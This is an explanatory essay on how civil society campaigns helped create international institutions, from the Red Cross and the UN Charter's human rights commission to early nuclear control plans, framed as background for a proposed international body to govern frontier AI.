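# How civil society campaigns have helped found international institutions, and what this means for a proposed AI body

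## What does it mean for civil society to help found an international institution?

International institutions are standing bodies, such as courts, agencies and inspectorates, that states create to deal with a matter jointly. Governments fund them and sit on their boards. In several cases, however, people outside government asked for the body long before most governments wanted it. Lawyers and human rights groups pressed for what became the International Criminal Court, advocates of wind and solar power for the International Renewable Energy Agency, and women's organisations for UN Women, the United Nations body for gender equality. In 2025 and 2026, campaigners similarly called for a body to govern frontier AI. Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time, which a few companies build, mostly in the United States and China.

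Past campaigns are the main evidence on whether a civil society demand for an AI body can succeed, but they are hard to interpret. Campaigners and governments both have reasons to claim credit for a success. Founding an institution also takes a series of separate acts, most of which only states can perform.

### Civil society, NGOs and institutions

Civil society means organised groups outside government and business, such as charities, unions, churches, professional bodies and campaigns. In 2003 UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan asked a panel led by former Brazilian president Fernando Henrique Cardoso to review how the UN dealt with such groups. The panel's report (United Nations, 2004) defines civil society as the associations, outside family, friends and business, that citizens join voluntarily to advance their interests, ideas and ideologies. The panel acknowledged that no definition is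 "correct" and that the boundaries are blurred. For example, some people count foundations funded by industrial money as civil society, while others count them as private sector.

Civil society groups that deal with states usually take the legal form of a non-governmental organisation, or NGO. The UN uses the term more broadly, for any relevant organisation that is neither a central government nor created by a decision of one or more governments. This includes business associations and associations of parliamentarians, so a count of the NGOs at a UN conference may include industry lobbies. The everyday sense of the term, a group that seeks some benefit for the public, is more useful for judging campaigns.

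An international institution is a standing body that states create by treaty or by resolution, with its own staff, budget or judges. Lawyers often use a narrower definition. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on the responsibility of international organizations, with commentaries* (2011) requires an international organisation to have a founding instrument under international law and its own legal personality, which lets it hold rights and duties separately from its members. The Commission, a UN body of legal experts, wrote this definition only to decide when an organisation is responsible for its own wrongful acts. An office within the UN may not meet it, but a campaign that wins a new office with staff and money has still achieved something. The Commission also noted that an international organisation, unlike a state, has no general competence. It has only the functions that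 states give it, so a campaign may help found a body that lacks the powers the campaign wanted.

A campaign can win a treaty without winning an institution. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, following the Vienna Convention of 1969, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title. Many treaties only set rules. The classic early campaign, described in World Politics Review's *The Role of NGOs in Global Governance*, is Henri Dunant's. Shocked by seeing the aftermath of a battle, he wrote a book that led to the creation of the Red Cross committee. The committee lobbied the major governments, which concluded the first Geneva Convention in 1864, five years after the battle. The convention set rules on the care of wounded soldiers but created no court, agency or inspectorate. The organisation that lasted was the committee, which was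 private.

Some treaties fall between setting rules and creating an institution. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) gives the example of human rights treaties under which independent committees oversee how states carry out their promises. The parties to the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer did not agree on a detailed procedure for dealing with violators until 1992. Many disarmament treaties include some form of verification, meaning inspections or technical checks of whether states or companies keep an agreement. Verification generally requires an organization to employ inspectors, which is one reason demands for strict rules tend to become demands for an institution.

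### From a proposal to a working body

Agenda-setting means getting governments to take up a question they would otherwise have left alone. It is the step at which outsiders need the least permission. They can publish, organise, gather evidence and embarrass ministers. The Cardoso panel thought this was becoming the normal way for new issues to arrive. Governments had once talked among themselves until they agreed to act, but by 2004 the panel thought a movement and a swell of public opinion were increasingly likely to come first. It said people outside the state were often the prime movers on gender, climate change, debt, landmines and AIDS. The panel took most of its proposals from consultations, many of them with civil society groups, so this is partly civil society's view of itself.

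Governments must then agree to negotiate and settle what the talks will cover, an agreement called the mandate. A UN body may convene a conference, or willing governments may hold one outside the UN. Delegates can later refuse to discuss whatever the mandate leaves out. Campaigners have no vote on the mandate, so they need governments to argue for their proposal. They often work with a core group, a small set of governments that cooperates closely with them to steer the talks. A larger and looser set of sympathetic states is called a like-minded group.

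When delegates negotiate a text, outsiders can do more than their formal position suggests. In *From Outside Contributors to Inside Participants*, Hill (2008) studied the landmine and criminal court talks of the 1990s through documents and interviews with participants. She found that NGOs set the agenda, shaped the conference agendas, supplied knowledge and analysis, negotiated with and between states, and drafted text. Some NGO members sat on state delegations. NGOs also kept track of who held which position and reported on the talks, which helped states that could not follow every meeting. *April 5 Reaction Paper* (Greenspan, 2005), a student's summary of an article on environmental talks, also mentions lurking in corridors, phoning delegates, and searching bins and photocopiers for papers.

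Hill concluded that NGOs in her two cases took part in making international law, contrary to the accepted view that only states make it. Her evidence is good on what NGOs can do but weaker on how much they usually matter, because she chose two negotiations with unprecedented NGO involvement, and both ended in a treaty.

Adoption is the formal act that settles a treaty's text. At a conference, it requires the votes of two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. When states negotiate a treaty within an international organisation, one of the organisation's organs usually adopts it by resolution. The voting rule affects what a campaign can hope for, because a few opponents cannot block the text under the two-thirds rule, but a consensus requirement gives each of them something close to a veto. At this stage, campaigners lobby the undecided delegations.

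Signature comes next, though outsiders often mistake it for the final step. Only a head of state, a head of government, a foreign minister or someone with written authority from one of them may sign. Signing most multilateral treaties obliges a state, in good faith, not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose while it decides whether to ratify, but does not bind it to carry out the treaty. Because signing commits a government to fairly little, campaigners can often get a signature, and they can then hold the government to it as a public promise.

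Ratification is the international act by which a state consents to be bound by a treaty it has signed. The word is also often used for the domestic approval a state needs first, and the United Nations handbook warns against confusing the two. The state does what its constitution requires, often holding a vote in parliament, then deposits a document with the treaty's official keeper, who for more than 550 treaties is the UN Secretary-General. A parliament's vote has no international effect until the document is deposited. There is generally no deadline, so a government can sign a treaty and leave it unratified for decades.

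A campaign also faces the officials or legislators who can block a government's commitment. *Beyond Consultation* (Gartner, 2010) describes the International Trade Organization, which governments planned after the Second World War. The plan would have let NGOs receive key documents, propose agenda items and speak at conferences, but the United States Congress never approved it. To avoid that outcome, campaigners have to lobby legislators country by country and, where a government lacks capacity, help draft national laws. Annan observed in 2000 that many states stayed out of treaties because they lacked the expertise and resources to join, especially where they needed new legislation.

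Entry into force is the moment a treaty takes legal effect. The negotiators set the conditions, and these vary enormously:

- The 1967 Protocol on refugees needed six states to join.
- The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, needed sixty.
- The 2006 agreement on tropical timber needed, for full entry into force, 12 producer countries with at least 60 per cent of the votes and 10 consumer countries with 60 per cent of imports.
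- The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests needs every state on an annexed list, so a single listed state can keep it out of force indefinitely.

A low threshold for entry into force lets an institution start early, perhaps without the states that matter most. A hold-out is a state that stays outside an institution and weakens its work by doing so. The threshold determines whether other states wait for hold-outs, but it can't make them join. Civil society groups can influence the choice of threshold, but only while the text is still being negotiated. After entry into force, states still have to find staff, premises and a first budget.

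### Creation by resolution

The UN General Assembly, in which every member state has a vote, can also create a body by resolution. It created UN Women this way on 2 July 2010, and no state had to sign or ratify anything. According to UN Women, resolution 64/289 established the entity from 1 January 2011, six months after the vote, and gave it an Executive Board of governments to supervise its operations. The UN record of the July meeting shows that UN Women took over the work of existing UN offices for women, including the UN Development Fund for Women.

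When the UN General Assembly creates a body by resolution, campaigners do not have to win over national parliaments and can concentrate their lobbying on foreign ministries and diplomats in New York. However, the body's powers are limited. Although a resolution can reorganize the UN's own offices and staff, it does not by itself make a state accept inspectors or a court's jurisdiction. A later Assembly can also revise what an earlier one set up. When it created UN Women, the Assembly scheduled a review of the entity's work.

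The two routes are easy to confuse because the Assembly sometimes adopts the text of a treaty by resolution. Such a treaty still needs to be ratified.

### How to tell whether campaigners made a difference

Only states can formally found an international institution, so civil society can help only by changing what states do. Betsill and Corell (2001), in *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations*, complained that scholars largely took such influence for granted. They proposed that NGOs have influence when they intentionally pass on information that alters negotiators' behaviour, and they asked for more systematic evidence of this.

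A workable test of influence is therefore whether one can show what the campaigners asked for, how the request reached the people who decided, and what would probably have happened without it. The request must have been recorded before the decision, because campaigners can easily claim afterwards that they wanted whatever the governments agreed. The route to the decision-makers may be a meeting, a draft that a delegation took up, or a minister who answered to a voting bloc, and it is often the worst documented part. Hill noted that NGOs made many suggestions for wording in both her cases, but that there were no consistent records of them.

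Any account of what would have happened without a campaign is a judgement. A phrase proposed by an NGO may appear in the final treaty because a government had the same idea, or because both were responding to the same war. The best available evidence is usually the position governments held before the campaign began, or the course of a similar negotiation elsewhere. *A Comparative Look at NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations* (Corell and Betsill, 2001) takes the second approach, applying one framework to the talks on desertification and to those on the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate agreement. Without a campaign, governments might still have created the same institution ten years later, or a weaker one at the same time.

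Attending the founding conference does not satisfy any part of this test. When the United Nations was founded in 1945, Gartner counts 1,200 voluntary associations present, and as many as 42 NGOs had invitations to advise the American delegation. Yet the charter at first contained no provision for formally consulting such groups. Article 71, under which the Economic and Social Council may make "suitable arrangements for consultation" with NGOs, was added only after aggressive lobbying by the World Federation of Trade Unions. The case for influence on that clause is fairly strong, because a group demanded it and lobbied for it, and the earlier text gives some idea of what the charter would have looked like otherwise. Even so, the clause gave NGOs less than a seat, since the charter distinguishes consultation from participation without a vote. The attendance figure is not evidence that the associations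 helped bring the UN itself into being, because governments had already decided to hold the conference, and groups gather where a decision is near. Nearly sixty years later, the Cardoso panel found that many groups could speak at the UN but felt that doing so had little effect on outcomes.

Campaigners' own accounts need the same scrutiny. On 1 July 2010, the day before the Assembly's vote, the coalition that had lobbied for UN Women celebrated its creation, which WEDO's *UN Women Born* (2010) described in its headline as following four years of advocacy. The demand and the dates are clear, but the same statement traces the demand back to the UN's appointment of a panel on the coherence of its own system, so officials had already opened the question of reform when the campaign began. The campaign may still deserve credit, but its share cannot be determined from its own account alone. It would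 also help to know what governments planned to do with the panel's advice before the lobbying started.

It is better to ask three questions about each institution: who had the idea, who made governments act, and who shaped the result. Different people may do each of these, so a single verdict of "influential" or "not influential" would hide too much. For example, a lawyer may sketch a court that governments ignore for decades until a war makes them want one, and an NGO coalition may then arrive in time to win two or three clauses. Separate theories address why governments act at one moment and not at another.

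The evidence for the three answers varies in quality. Proposals are dated, so researchers can usually trace the origin of an idea, at least roughly. Successive drafts show who changed the text, if somebody kept them. A government's reasons for acting are the hardest to establish, because ministers decide in private and explain their decisions later, when they may praise campaigners only because it is politically useful.

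## Did citizens' movements create the international organisations of 1864 to 1945?

Between 1864 and 1945, people outside government proposed most of the new international bodies before governments took them up. In fewer cases, they also made governments act, and governments nearly always decided what powers the new body would have. Campaigners' influence is best documented in the United Nations Charter of 1945, where it shows in particular clauses rather than in the organisation as a whole.

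### From the Red Cross to the League of Nations

Henri Dunant's campaign has the clearest claim to influence, because he proposed an international agreement in print two years before governments adopted one, and the campaigners took the proposal to governments. He ended his book, *A Memory of Solferino* (1862), by asking every country to organise volunteers in peacetime to care for wounded soldiers, and asking governments to agree on an international principle to protect them. In 1863 he and four other citizens of Geneva formed a committee to pursue both requests, and it invited governments to a first meeting that October. The committee needed a friendly government to call a diplomatic conference. The Swiss government did so, and twelve states signed the convention there in August 1864. Ferdinando Palasciano, a surgeon in Naples, had argued in 1861 that armies should treat the wounded as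 neutral, so a similar rule might have come later without Dunant.

The Permanent Court of Arbitration, which states founded at The Hague in 1899, had more mixed origins, because campaigners promoted the idea but Tsar Nicholas II of Russia called the conference that created it. Peace societies had asked for decades that states submit their disputes to arbitrators, and in 1895 the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an association of members of parliaments, adopted a plan for a permanent court. The tsar's first invitation, in 1898, concerned limits on armaments, and a second Russian circular added arbitration a few months later. Campaigners such as the Austrian novelist Bertha von Suttner and the British journalist W. T. Stead drummed up public support and lobbied delegates. The British delegate proposed the permanent tribunal, and Germany dropped its opposition only once the text left arbitration voluntary.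 The resulting court consisted of a list of arbitrators and a small office, with no sitting judges.

The International Labour Organization of 1919 also had a private forerunner. In 1900 reformers and economists founded the International Association for Labour Legislation, which ran a labour office in Basel, partly with government subsidies. Its work led to two treaties in 1906, one against white phosphorus in matches and one against night work by women in industry, before the war interrupted it. Trade unions demanded labour clauses in the peace settlement, and after the Russian Revolution governments had strong reasons of their own to offer workers something. At the Paris peace conference a commission under Samuel Gompers, the head of the American Federation of Labor, worked from a draft by British officials. The commission gave employers' and workers' representatives votes alongside governments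 in the new organisation, which almost no other international institution has done since. The Association had shown that labour treaties were possible, but the unions and the fear of revolution probably did more to make governments act in 1919.

Citizens' societies called for a league of nations during the First World War. The League of Nations Society in Britain and the League to Enforce Peace in the United States, led by former president William Howard Taft, both date from 1915. President Woodrow Wilson endorsed the principle in a speech to the American group in May 1916, which is the clearest link between the societies and a decision-maker. He did not adopt the group's detailed programme, and the League's Covenant grew mainly out of British and American official drafts. The American group also failed to win over the Senate, which rejected the Treaty of Versailles, including the Covenant,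 and the United States never joined the League.

The refugee case of 1921 is smaller, but the evidence for influence is better, because relief organisations made a specific request directly to the body that decided. More than a million people had fled Russia after the revolution and civil war. In February 1921 the International Committee of the Red Cross and other relief organisations met in Geneva and asked the League to appoint a commissioner for the refugees. The League's Council agreed within months, and the Norwegian explorer Fridtjof Nansen took the post that year. Governments that were paying to support refugees had good reason to welcome the request. They also limited their commitment by having the League pay for administration and leaving private agencies to raise most of the money for relief.

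Private citizens could also win a treaty that created no institution. In 1927 James Shotwell, a historian at Columbia University, suggested to the French foreign minister, Aristide Briand, a treaty ruling out war between France and the United States. *Civil Society and International Human Rights* (Mitoma 2008) argues that the resulting Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928 owed its final shape more to public enthusiasm than to either government. The pact renounced war but set up nothing to enforce the promise. Shotwell was ambivalent about the result, and ten years later he helped lead a campaign for an international organisation.

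### The Commission to Study the Organization of Peace

Clark Eichelberger ran the League of Nations Association, which campaigned for the United States to join the League. By the end of 1938 he had concluded that the League needed a massive overhaul. In 1939 his association set up a private study group, the Commission to Study the Organization of Peace, modelled on the official group that Wilson had used to prepare for the peace of 1919. Shotwell was its chairman and Eichelberger its director, and it never had more than 120 members during the war.

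Mitoma, who worked from Eichelberger's papers, credits this group more than any other with making human rights an Allied aim. The dates partly support him. In June 1940 Quincy Wright, an international lawyer at the University of Chicago, proposed to the Commission that a future world organisation draft an international bill of rights. In its first report, in November 1940, the Commission said that nations must accept certain human and cultural rights "in their constitutions and in international covenants". Two months later President Franklin Roosevelt gave his Four Freedoms speech.

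However, Mitoma records that Roosevelt was already talking about "five freedoms" in July 1940, before the Commission had published anything substantial. The words "human rights" entered the Allies' declaration of January 1942 while the White House and the State Department were drafting it, and Mitoma concedes that the record does not show exactly how. Shotwell had called for an international bill of rights on the radio in December 1941, two days before Roosevelt gave a similar speech. This shows that the two men were thinking alike, but it is weak evidence that one influenced the other.

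The Commission's access to officials is better evidence. Eichelberger had at least eight private meetings with Roosevelt between 1936 and 1944. In 1942 the State Department brought him and Shotwell onto its postwar planning committee. The committee's working draft was a plan that the Commission had developed and Shotwell presented. The department copied the preamble of its first draft constitution for the new organisation from that plan, including a "common program of human rights". Shotwell also sat on the subcommittee that finished a draft bill of rights in December 1942. Officials kept this draft close to existing American law, leaving out enforceable economic and social rights and any mention of racial discrimination.

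In autumn 1943 Secretary of State Cordell Hull closed the planning to outsiders. The four great powers then agreed in Moscow to create the United Nations and drafted its main design at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington in 1944. Governments settled the veto at Yalta in February 1945. Campaigners can therefore claim little credit for the Security Council, the part governments cared about most.

The American government also had some interest in human rights at that stage. In *Progress Report on Dumbarton Oaks Conversations*, a memorandum he wrote as Under Secretary of State, Stettinius described proposing a paragraph that would have made each state responsible for respecting its people's rights. The British delegate feared that the organisation might criticise how member states ran their own affairs. The Soviet delegate thought the subject irrelevant to a security organisation. The published draft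 mentioned human rights only once, in its chapter on economic and social cooperation.

### The consultants at San Francisco

The conference that completed the UN Charter opened in San Francisco on 25 April 1945. The State Department had invited 42 American organisations to send consultants, including unions, churches, farmers' and business associations, Jewish organisations and the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People. On 1 May the US delegation told the consultants that it would propose general language on human rights but no specific mechanism. The next day the delegate Virginia Gildersleeve told a consultant to expect no amendment naming a human rights commission.

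The consultants had only that day to change the delegation's mind, because 2 May was the deadline for amendments. A small group drafted a letter. It included Eichelberger, Shotwell, Frederick Nolde of the Federal Council of Churches, and Joseph Proskauer and Jacob Blaustein of the American Jewish Committee. They asked for four changes to the draft:

- The Charter should list respect for human rights among the organisation's purposes.
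- It should state as a principle that human rights are a matter of international concern, and list some rights that all members would secure.
- It should add human rights to the tasks of the General Assembly.
- It should require the Economic and Social Council to have a human rights commission.

They had 21 signatures by five o'clock, when they met Edward Stettinius, now Secretary of State. Proskauer told him that if the delegation did not fight for the proposals, it would lose American public support and never get the Charter ratified. Philip Murray, president of the Congress of Industrial Organizations, said that all of labour agreed.

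Gaer (2020), in *Making a Difference*, cites the delegation's minutes, which show that Stettinius read the whole letter to his colleagues half an hour later. He argued that they should propose the changes even if they might fail, because being able to say that they had tried would carry weight with the public. No one objected to naming a commission. Gaer directs an institute of the American Jewish Committee and wrote to celebrate its role, but the minutes she cites also limit how much can be credited to the letter. Senator Arthur Vandenberg pointed out that two of the four changes were already on a list that the delegation had sent to President Truman on 19 April. The human rights commission was not on that list.

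The other powers resisted at first. The US State Department's *Minutes of the Second Four-Power Consultative Meeting on Charter Proposals* record that on 3 May the British delegate, Clement Attlee, wanted to give the Council a general power to set up commissions without naming any. The Soviet foreign minister did not object, and a subcommittee adopted the British wording. Harold Stassen, another American delegate, insisted on trying again, and when the four powers next discussed it, Attlee agreed to name the commission. Mitoma attributes the change to an impassioned speech by Isaiah Bowman, an adviser to the delegation. In Gaer's account of the minutes, Bowman simply told the meeting that the United States wanted more.

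The naming of a human rights commission is the best evidence of campaigners' influence in the Charter. The Commission to Study the Organization of Peace had asked for a permanent one in a report of May 1944 and in a national radio broadcast in February 1945. On 2 May, officials told the consultants that the Charter would not name one, but they reversed themselves that evening, giving public opinion as a reason.

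It is less clear what would have happened without the consultants. According to a JTA news report of the time, *Reports of Massacres Shock San Francisco Delegates*, part of the American delegation already favoured a human rights commission. An adviser had also assured the consultants on 1 May that one "can and will be worked out later". The Council might well have created it under a general power. The consultants won a guarantee in Article 68 of the Charter, which obliges the Council to set up a commission for the promotion of human rights. That commission drafted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the General Assembly adopted in 1948.

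Accounts also differ on which group deserves the credit. Mitoma gives most of it to the Commission to Study the Organization of Peace, while Gaer stresses Proskauer and Blaustein. Shotwell, a member of the Commission, praised both. JTA's 1945 article *Prof. Shotwell Lauds Efforts of Davis and Proskauer* reports him as saying that the amendment was added at the consultants' insistence and that his Commission had first developed the proposal.

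### Which clauses came from whom

The origins of the other clauses on rights are more mixed:

| Provision | Who asked for it | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights among the UN's purposes | The consultants; several Latin American governments | The four powers accepted it |
| Human rights among the General Assembly's tasks | The consultants | The four powers accepted it |
| Rights for all "without distinction as to race, language, religion, or sex" | The Soviet Union; the consultants' letter also had a non-discrimination clause | The United States accepted the Soviet wording |
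| Equal rights and self-determination of peoples | The Soviet Union | The four powers accepted it |
| The rights to work and to education | The Soviet Union | The four powers left both out of their joint text |
| A list of rights that members must secure | The consultants; Panama and Cuba offered fuller lists | The US delegation did not put it to the other powers |
| No UN intervention in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state | The four powers | They moved it into the Charter's opening principles |

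The ban on intervention was partly a concession to win agreement on the other provisions. The consultants had wanted the Charter's principles to commit members to human rights. A subcommittee of the four powers proposed the ban, known as the domestic jurisdiction clause, for the same chapter, and Mitoma thinks this helped persuade the British and Soviet governments to accept the human rights commission. One of the two Americans on that subcommittee was John Foster Dulles, a member of the Commission to Study the Organization of Peace. Eichelberger counted 43 of its members at San Francisco, some on the official staff, but Dulles's case suggests that not all of them worked for its programme once they were serving a government.

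Private lawyers may also have helped shape the non-discrimination clause. *How American International Lawyers Prepared for the San Francisco Bill of Rights*, an essay in the American Journal of International Law, treats it as a neglected contribution and examines its origin. The Soviet delegation proposed the wording to the four powers, but somebody else may have written an earlier version.

The dates do not support stronger claims about the groups' influence. *Human Rights NGOs* (1999) says that the phrase "human rights" was virtually unknown at the end of the war and that NGOs made it a core element of the Charter, but Roosevelt had used it in his message to Congress in January 1941, and the Allies had put it in their joint declaration a year later. Latin American governments had also adopted the cause for their own reasons, and their conference in Mexico City had called for international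 protection of individual rights two months before San Francisco. Once the four powers had agreed their amendments, the American delegation worked to stop smaller states from adding further commitments.

Without the American consultants, the Charter would probably still have mentioned human rights in more than one place, but it would have been less likely to name a human rights commission. The small states that wanted stronger language needed American support, and the consultants were the ones pressing the American delegation.

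### Article 71

The Dumbarton Oaks draft of the Charter did not include Article 71, the clause on consulting NGOs. Gartner credits the clause to the World Federation of Trade Unions, but unions founded that body only in October 1945, after states had signed the Charter. Mathews-Schultz (2020), in *The Untold History of the United Nations, the US State Department*, finds that American civic organisations were instrumental in securing it. Their influence is easier to believe here than on the UN's purposes, because the clause mainly benefited the groups themselves and no great power had proposed it in 1944.

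Willetts (1996), in *Consultative Status for NGOs at the UN*, counts the clause as one of two major amendments that NGOs obtained in 1945. The other made human rights a purpose of the UN. He also notes that NGOs failed to get any role in the General Assembly or the Security Council. Governments regarded NGOs as non-political and confined them to economic and social questions.

The words "suitable arrangements" left governments to decide what consultation meant. In June 1946 the Economic and Social Council sorted NGOs into three categories, and only those in the top category could expect to address the Council or its committees. The trade union federation wanted more, and the French and Soviet delegations took its demands to the General Assembly, which recommended that the federation have the right to put items on the Council's agenda. The United States had opposed any special rights for the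 federation, and after losing that vote it got the Assembly to endorse equal treatment for all NGOs in the top category. In 1947 the Council allowed those NGOs to introduce agenda items but refused to let them convene its sessions. They placed only eight items on the agenda between 1947 and 1949.

Governments could also withdraw the status. In July 1950, while the Soviet Union was boycotting the Council, the Western majority removed two NGOs that it considered communist fronts and demoted a third. Even so, nearly a thousand NGOs were dealing with the Council by the early 1990s. Willetts points out that no major parliament lets NGOs place items on its agenda or speak from the floor.

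### The State Department's campaign

The main evidence against the view that citizens' movements founded the UN is that the American government organised much of the public support for it. Haynes and Ignatieff's *Mobilizing Public Support for the United Nations* traces this to Roosevelt's determination to avoid a defeat in the Senate like Wilson's. In October 1944 John Dickey, who ran the State Department's new public affairs office, advised that public opinion had to be won before the final treaty talks. He thought organised groups were among the best ways to win it because they had experience of educating the public. Stettinius agreed to give supportive groups as much help as possible.

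Between October 1944 and June 1945 the department held 335 meetings with NGO leaders and gave out almost 2.2 million copies of its publications. It endorsed about 500 speaking engagements in seven months, compared with 57 speeches in the first half of 1944. Haynes and Ignatieff think the Commission to Study the Organization of Peace was probably the department's most important ally. Senator Robert Taft called the department's campaign "nation-wide propaganda" and suggested that it broke a law against spending public money to influence Congress, though he did not demand an investigation.

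Officials did not intend the consultants at San Francisco to make policy. Haynes and Ignatieff describe the invitations as a reward for the groups' help. The US State Department's *Minutes of the Second Meeting (Executive, Session) of the United States Delegation*, from March 1945, show delegates worrying about how to deal with the many organisations that wanted to attend. Archibald MacLeish, an Assistant Secretary of State, said the department would have to make people feel they could come, without inviting them. Henry Atkinson of the Church Peace Union, one of the consultants, accepted the limited role. He wrote in the Carnegie Council's *First Hand Report from the San Francisco Conference* that the group was neither to form policy nor to act as a pressure group, and that it would report to the "folks back home".

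This evidence weakens any claim that public pressure forced the American government into the UN, but it does not show that the government invented the demand. The Commission to Study the Organization of Peace was five years old when the department's campaign began, and by September 1944 a large group of NGOs was already planning its own campaign and asking Dickey what the department intended to do. Mathews-Schultz argues that the department's campaign helped existing groups grow and subsidised new ones, so some of the support was probably new.

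The effect on opinion is uncertain. When the conference opened, 81 per cent of people polled wanted the United States to join a world organisation with police power. However, Haynes and Ignatieff say that the administration had little polling data when it started, so there is no good baseline for comparison.

The groups also had their own reasons to cooperate. Mitoma shows that the Commission disliked the Dumbarton Oaks draft but feared that opposing it would repeat the defeat of 1919, so it campaigned for the draft in public while lobbying for changes. This campaigning gave the consultants some leverage, because the government had come to rely on them to win over the public. Proskauer's warning on 2 May about ratification would have mattered much less if the State Department had not needed their help.

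It is harder to credit the groups with ratification itself. Roosevelt put Vandenberg, a leading Republican on foreign policy and a longtime isolationist, on the delegation to the San Francisco conference. He also gave Dean Acheson a new State Department post dealing with Congress. A poll of 75 senators just after the conference found none opposed. In July 1945 the Senate approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2.

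## What did scientists and protesters achieve on nuclear weapons?

Scientists and protesters repeatedly got governments to discuss controlling nuclear weapons, but they never won the powerful international authority that atomic scientists wanted after 1945. Governments founded only one standing nuclear institution, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in 1957. It began as a proposal by President Dwight Eisenhower, and mass campaigning had very little to do with it. Protest mattered more from the late 1950s, when it affected what American and Soviet negotiators discussed and how soon they met.

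### The atomic scientists' movement

Physicists who knew of the bomb while it was still secret were the first to ask for international control. Niels Bohr, a Danish physicist, met Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt in 1944 and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start talks before an arms race began. Churchill thought Bohr was close to committing a crime. In July 1945 Leo Szilard, who had first conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, gathered 68 signatures at the University of Chicago for a petition against using the bomb on Japan. Neither effort changed policy, but *Struggling with The Bomb* (Ford, 2025) treats the petition as arguably the start of the disarmament movement.

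After Hiroshima the scientists could speak in public. Within months they had a national federation, a journal (the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*) and about thirty people lobbying in Washington. They warned that nobody could keep the "atomic secret" and that the Soviet Union might have a bomb within a few years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime Manhattan Project to build the bomb, expected the Soviet Union to take much longer. It tested its first bomb in August 1949.

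In November 1945 President Harry Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada called for a UN commission to work out how to confine atomic energy to peaceful uses. Stalin agreed in December, and the General Assembly created the UN Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) conclude in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that domestic pressure pushed Truman to commit to international control before his Secretary of State, James Byrnes, had tried to get anything from Moscow in return. The scientists were a leading source of that pressure, so they probably deserve some credit for the commitment.

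However, their share of the credit is hard to separate from that of officials. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, recommended international inspection to the Secretary of War in September 1944, almost a year before the public knew the bomb existed. Public opinion was also less clear than campaigners suggested. In September 1945 about 70 per cent of Americans polled did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90 per cent thought the United States could not keep it secret for long.

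The scientists put much of their effort into a domestic fight over whether soldiers or civilians should run American atomic energy. They got a civilian commission in August 1946. The historian Barton Bernstein, quoted by Zaidi and Dafoe, thinks the scientists gave this fight far more energy and thought than they gave to American plans for international control.

### The plans of 1946

In January 1946 Byrnes set up a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, to work out a policy. Acheson's committee passed the work to five consultants under David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, the Tennessee Valley Authority. One of them was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos bomb laboratory. The others knew little or nothing about atomic energy, so Oppenheimer taught them and then led the drafting. The resulting Acheson-Lilienthal report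 of March 1946 contained many of the ideas of the scientists' movement. It is easy to trace how these ideas reached decision-makers through Oppenheimer, though he was working as a government consultant. He had poor standing with President Truman, who had described him as a "cry-baby scientist" after a meeting in October 1945.

The consultants started from the fact that most of the work needed to produce nuclear power is also needed to produce a bomb. If each country ran its own plants and merely promised not to make weapons, an inspector would have to judge the intentions behind legal activities, and rival governments would never trust the result. The consultants therefore proposed that an Atomic Development Authority, rather than individual countries, do the dangerous work. It would own the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that made bomb material, and research explosives so that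 it could recognise misuse. Countries and companies could do safe work, such as research that did not involve explosives, under licence.

The Authority would spread its plants among many countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, others would have similar plants on theirs and could respond. The United States would hand over its own facilities in stages and keep its bombs until the system was working.

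The plan had technical and political gaps. It relied on "denaturing", or mixing reactor fuel with another form of the same element to make it useless for bombs. Groves and some scientists criticised this as impractical as soon as the report became public, and later experience supported them. The consultants also left open whether the United States would destroy its bombs or give them to the UN. They deliberately omitted penalties for violators because, according to OSTI's *international control*, a US Department of Energy history, they feared penalties would suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union.

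Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal, and gave him power to change it. The scientists disliked the appointment but could not prevent it. Baruch opened his speech to the UN commission on 14 June 1946 by saying, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with his own plan.

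| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous nuclear work | An international authority owns and runs it | The authority owns or manages it, but private companies do more of the mining and refining | States keep it |
| American bombs | The United States gives up its monopoly in stages, once the authority works | The United States stops making bombs and disposes of them once controls and penalties are in place | All states destroy their bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect |
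| Violations | No penalties specified | Swift punishment that no state can veto | Each state punishes violators under its own law; the Security Council veto applies |

### Why the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree

The order of the steps was a serious obstacle, because whichever side moved first would be exposed if the other backed out. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources. Henry Wallace, the American Secretary of Commerce, pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium supplies, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. Gromyko's order was just as one-sided, since the United States would have had to destroy its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building.

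Inspection was also a problem, because inspectors with enough access to reassure Washington would have learned a great deal about Soviet industry and defences. Stalin, who had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, opposed letting foreigners in. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's files, shows that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned Molotov that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. Within a month Molotov proposed a permanent international inspection body under the Security Council, and Stalin approved. The proposal probably changed only how the Soviet position was presented. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have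 given up his own bomb.

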